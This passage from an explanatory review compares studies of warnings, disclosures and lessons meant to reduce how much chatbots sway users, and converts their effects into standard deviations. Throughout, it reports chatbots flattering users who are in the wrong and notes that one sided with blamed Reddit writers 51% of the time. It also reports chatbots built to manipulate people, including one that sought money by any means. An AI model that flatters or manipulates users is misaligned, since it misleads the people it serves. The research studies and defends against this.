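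The sycophancy lesson did not improve people's final rankings or reduce the share of their mistakes that reappeared in the chatbot's advice. It did make the chatbot less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). Some of this drop may be a return to normal, because the chatbot's ordering of wrong items had matched this group's more closely to begin with.

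Even this success came from people changing what they typed, which changed the chatbot's replies, and not from people becoming more resistant. Both groups watched the video, so the experiment also can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helped.

Longer teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, another 2026 study, reports in its full title that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of AI in a science task.

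### Discernment or blanket distrust

Like experts, people who have had a warning or a lesson may resist because they judge advice better (discernment) or because they reject good and bad advice alike (blanket distrust). Puppart and Aru's results look more like distrust, as do those in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318 of work by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. In that work, people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

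DiGiuseppe and Robison's message was harmful by this standard because it helped people hold on to mistakes. It also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general (by 0.10 standard deviations) and made them less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20).

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This makes a broad loss of trust unlikely, but it doesn't show that people got better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Someone who still trusts AI in general can dismiss a sound argument after reading a warning, and questions like whether to keep the death penalty have no established correct answer against which to check people's judgments.

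The LLMimic tutorial reduced both donations to the charity and payments to the chatbot that tried to get money by any means. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial pledged more to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 versus $61). That could be a sign of discernment, but the tutorial also changed who agreed to pay, so these averages compare different kinds of people.

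### The effects in common units

Ibrahim and colleagues' banner warning of sycophancy had no significant effect on how right people felt about their own conduct. Comparing this result with cuts of 48% or 78% may overstate the banner's failure, because a percentage cut depends on how far the chatbot moved people in the first place. The table therefore gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Warning or lesson | Cut in influence | In standard deviations | 95% interval |
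|---|---|---|---|
| AI may have a motive to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% | about 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | about 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Bias against one's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Tags on manipulative replies (Smith and colleagues) | 78% | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| LLMimic (*Train Yourself as an LLM*) | not comparable | about 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
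| AI may agree when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | unknown | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |

Some of these conversions are rough. The figure for Orchinik and Rand is based on an assumed standard deviation of 27 points for attitudes, the value in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. Any standard deviation from 20 to 30 points would put the figure between 0.07 and 0.10. The figure for LLMimic is converted from an odds ratio with a standard formula, and the one for Smith and colleagues uses the spread of changes in people's beliefs instead of the spread of the beliefs themselves.

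In these units, Orchinik and Rand's successful warning and the unsuccessful sycophancy banner had about the same effect. Orchinik and Rand measured theirs more precisely, partly because they recorded each person's attitude before and after the conversation. Reporting effects as percentages therefore accounts for much of the contrast between those two studies. But it can't account for all of the contrast between the successful interventions and the banner, because the effects of the party message, the disclosure card and the tags are all above 0.19, the upper limit for the banner.

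### An opponent or an ally

Perhaps people find it easier to discount an opponent than an ally. A user can resist an opponent by keeping their opinion, but resisting an ally may mean arguing against it. The party message fits this idea, since it worked by making the same chatbot look like an opponent.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment provides some evidence against it. Their chatbot promoted an assigned policy whatever the user thought, so it agreed with people who already supported the policy. The researchers estimate that the disclosure raised mental counterarguing by about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale among the strongest supporters and by 0.8 among the strongest opponents. The difference between the two could easily be chance, so the disclosure seems to have made even people who agreed with the chatbot argue back. But this test covered counterarguing and anger, not attitude change,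 and supporters near the top of the attitude scale had little room to move.

The chatbot in Smith and colleagues' study behaved like a helpful adviser, so a friendly manner doesn't prevent a warning from working. However, the chatbot didn't agree with people, since it pushed beliefs they had mostly doubted at the start (about 36 out of 100 on average).

### Policies or oneself

Another possibility is that people defend their view of themselves more strongly than their view of a policy. The sycophancy banner had to make people doubt their own conduct in a quarrel, whereas changing their mind about zoning rules would hardly affect their self-respect. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly contrast sycophancy with misinformation, which concerns facts outside the user.

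The little evidence available points the other way. Marvel and Ju's warning labels also failed to reduce the overconfidence caused by sycophantic chatbots, in conversations about politics. If that result holds up, a chatbot's agreement is hard to counter with warnings even when the user's own behaviour isn't at issue, which favours the explanation about allies. Still, a label with a small effect of around 0.08 could also have seemed to fail. None of these studies tested a warning against praise of a person's work or abilities, where self-regard should matter most.

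### A weak warning

The sycophancy banner may also have done little because it was a weak warning. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people saw the chatbot and how much it influenced them, but the same gap appears in studies where the warning worked. Smith and colleagues' warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and its influence by 0.50. The party message lowered the chatbot's perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 and its influence by 0.22. The sycophancy banner lowered trust in the chatbot's ethics by only 0.18 and its influence by 0.08. These measures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that a warning that barely changes what people think of a chatbot won't much reduce its influence on their beliefs.

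A stronger warning about sycophancy would be difficult to model on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card. The card could quote the instructions given to their chatbot, but everyday sycophancy comes largely from training, so there is usually no instruction to disclose. A company could instead publish how often its chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong, like the 51% that Cheng and colleagues reported for posts where Reddit readers had blamed the writer.
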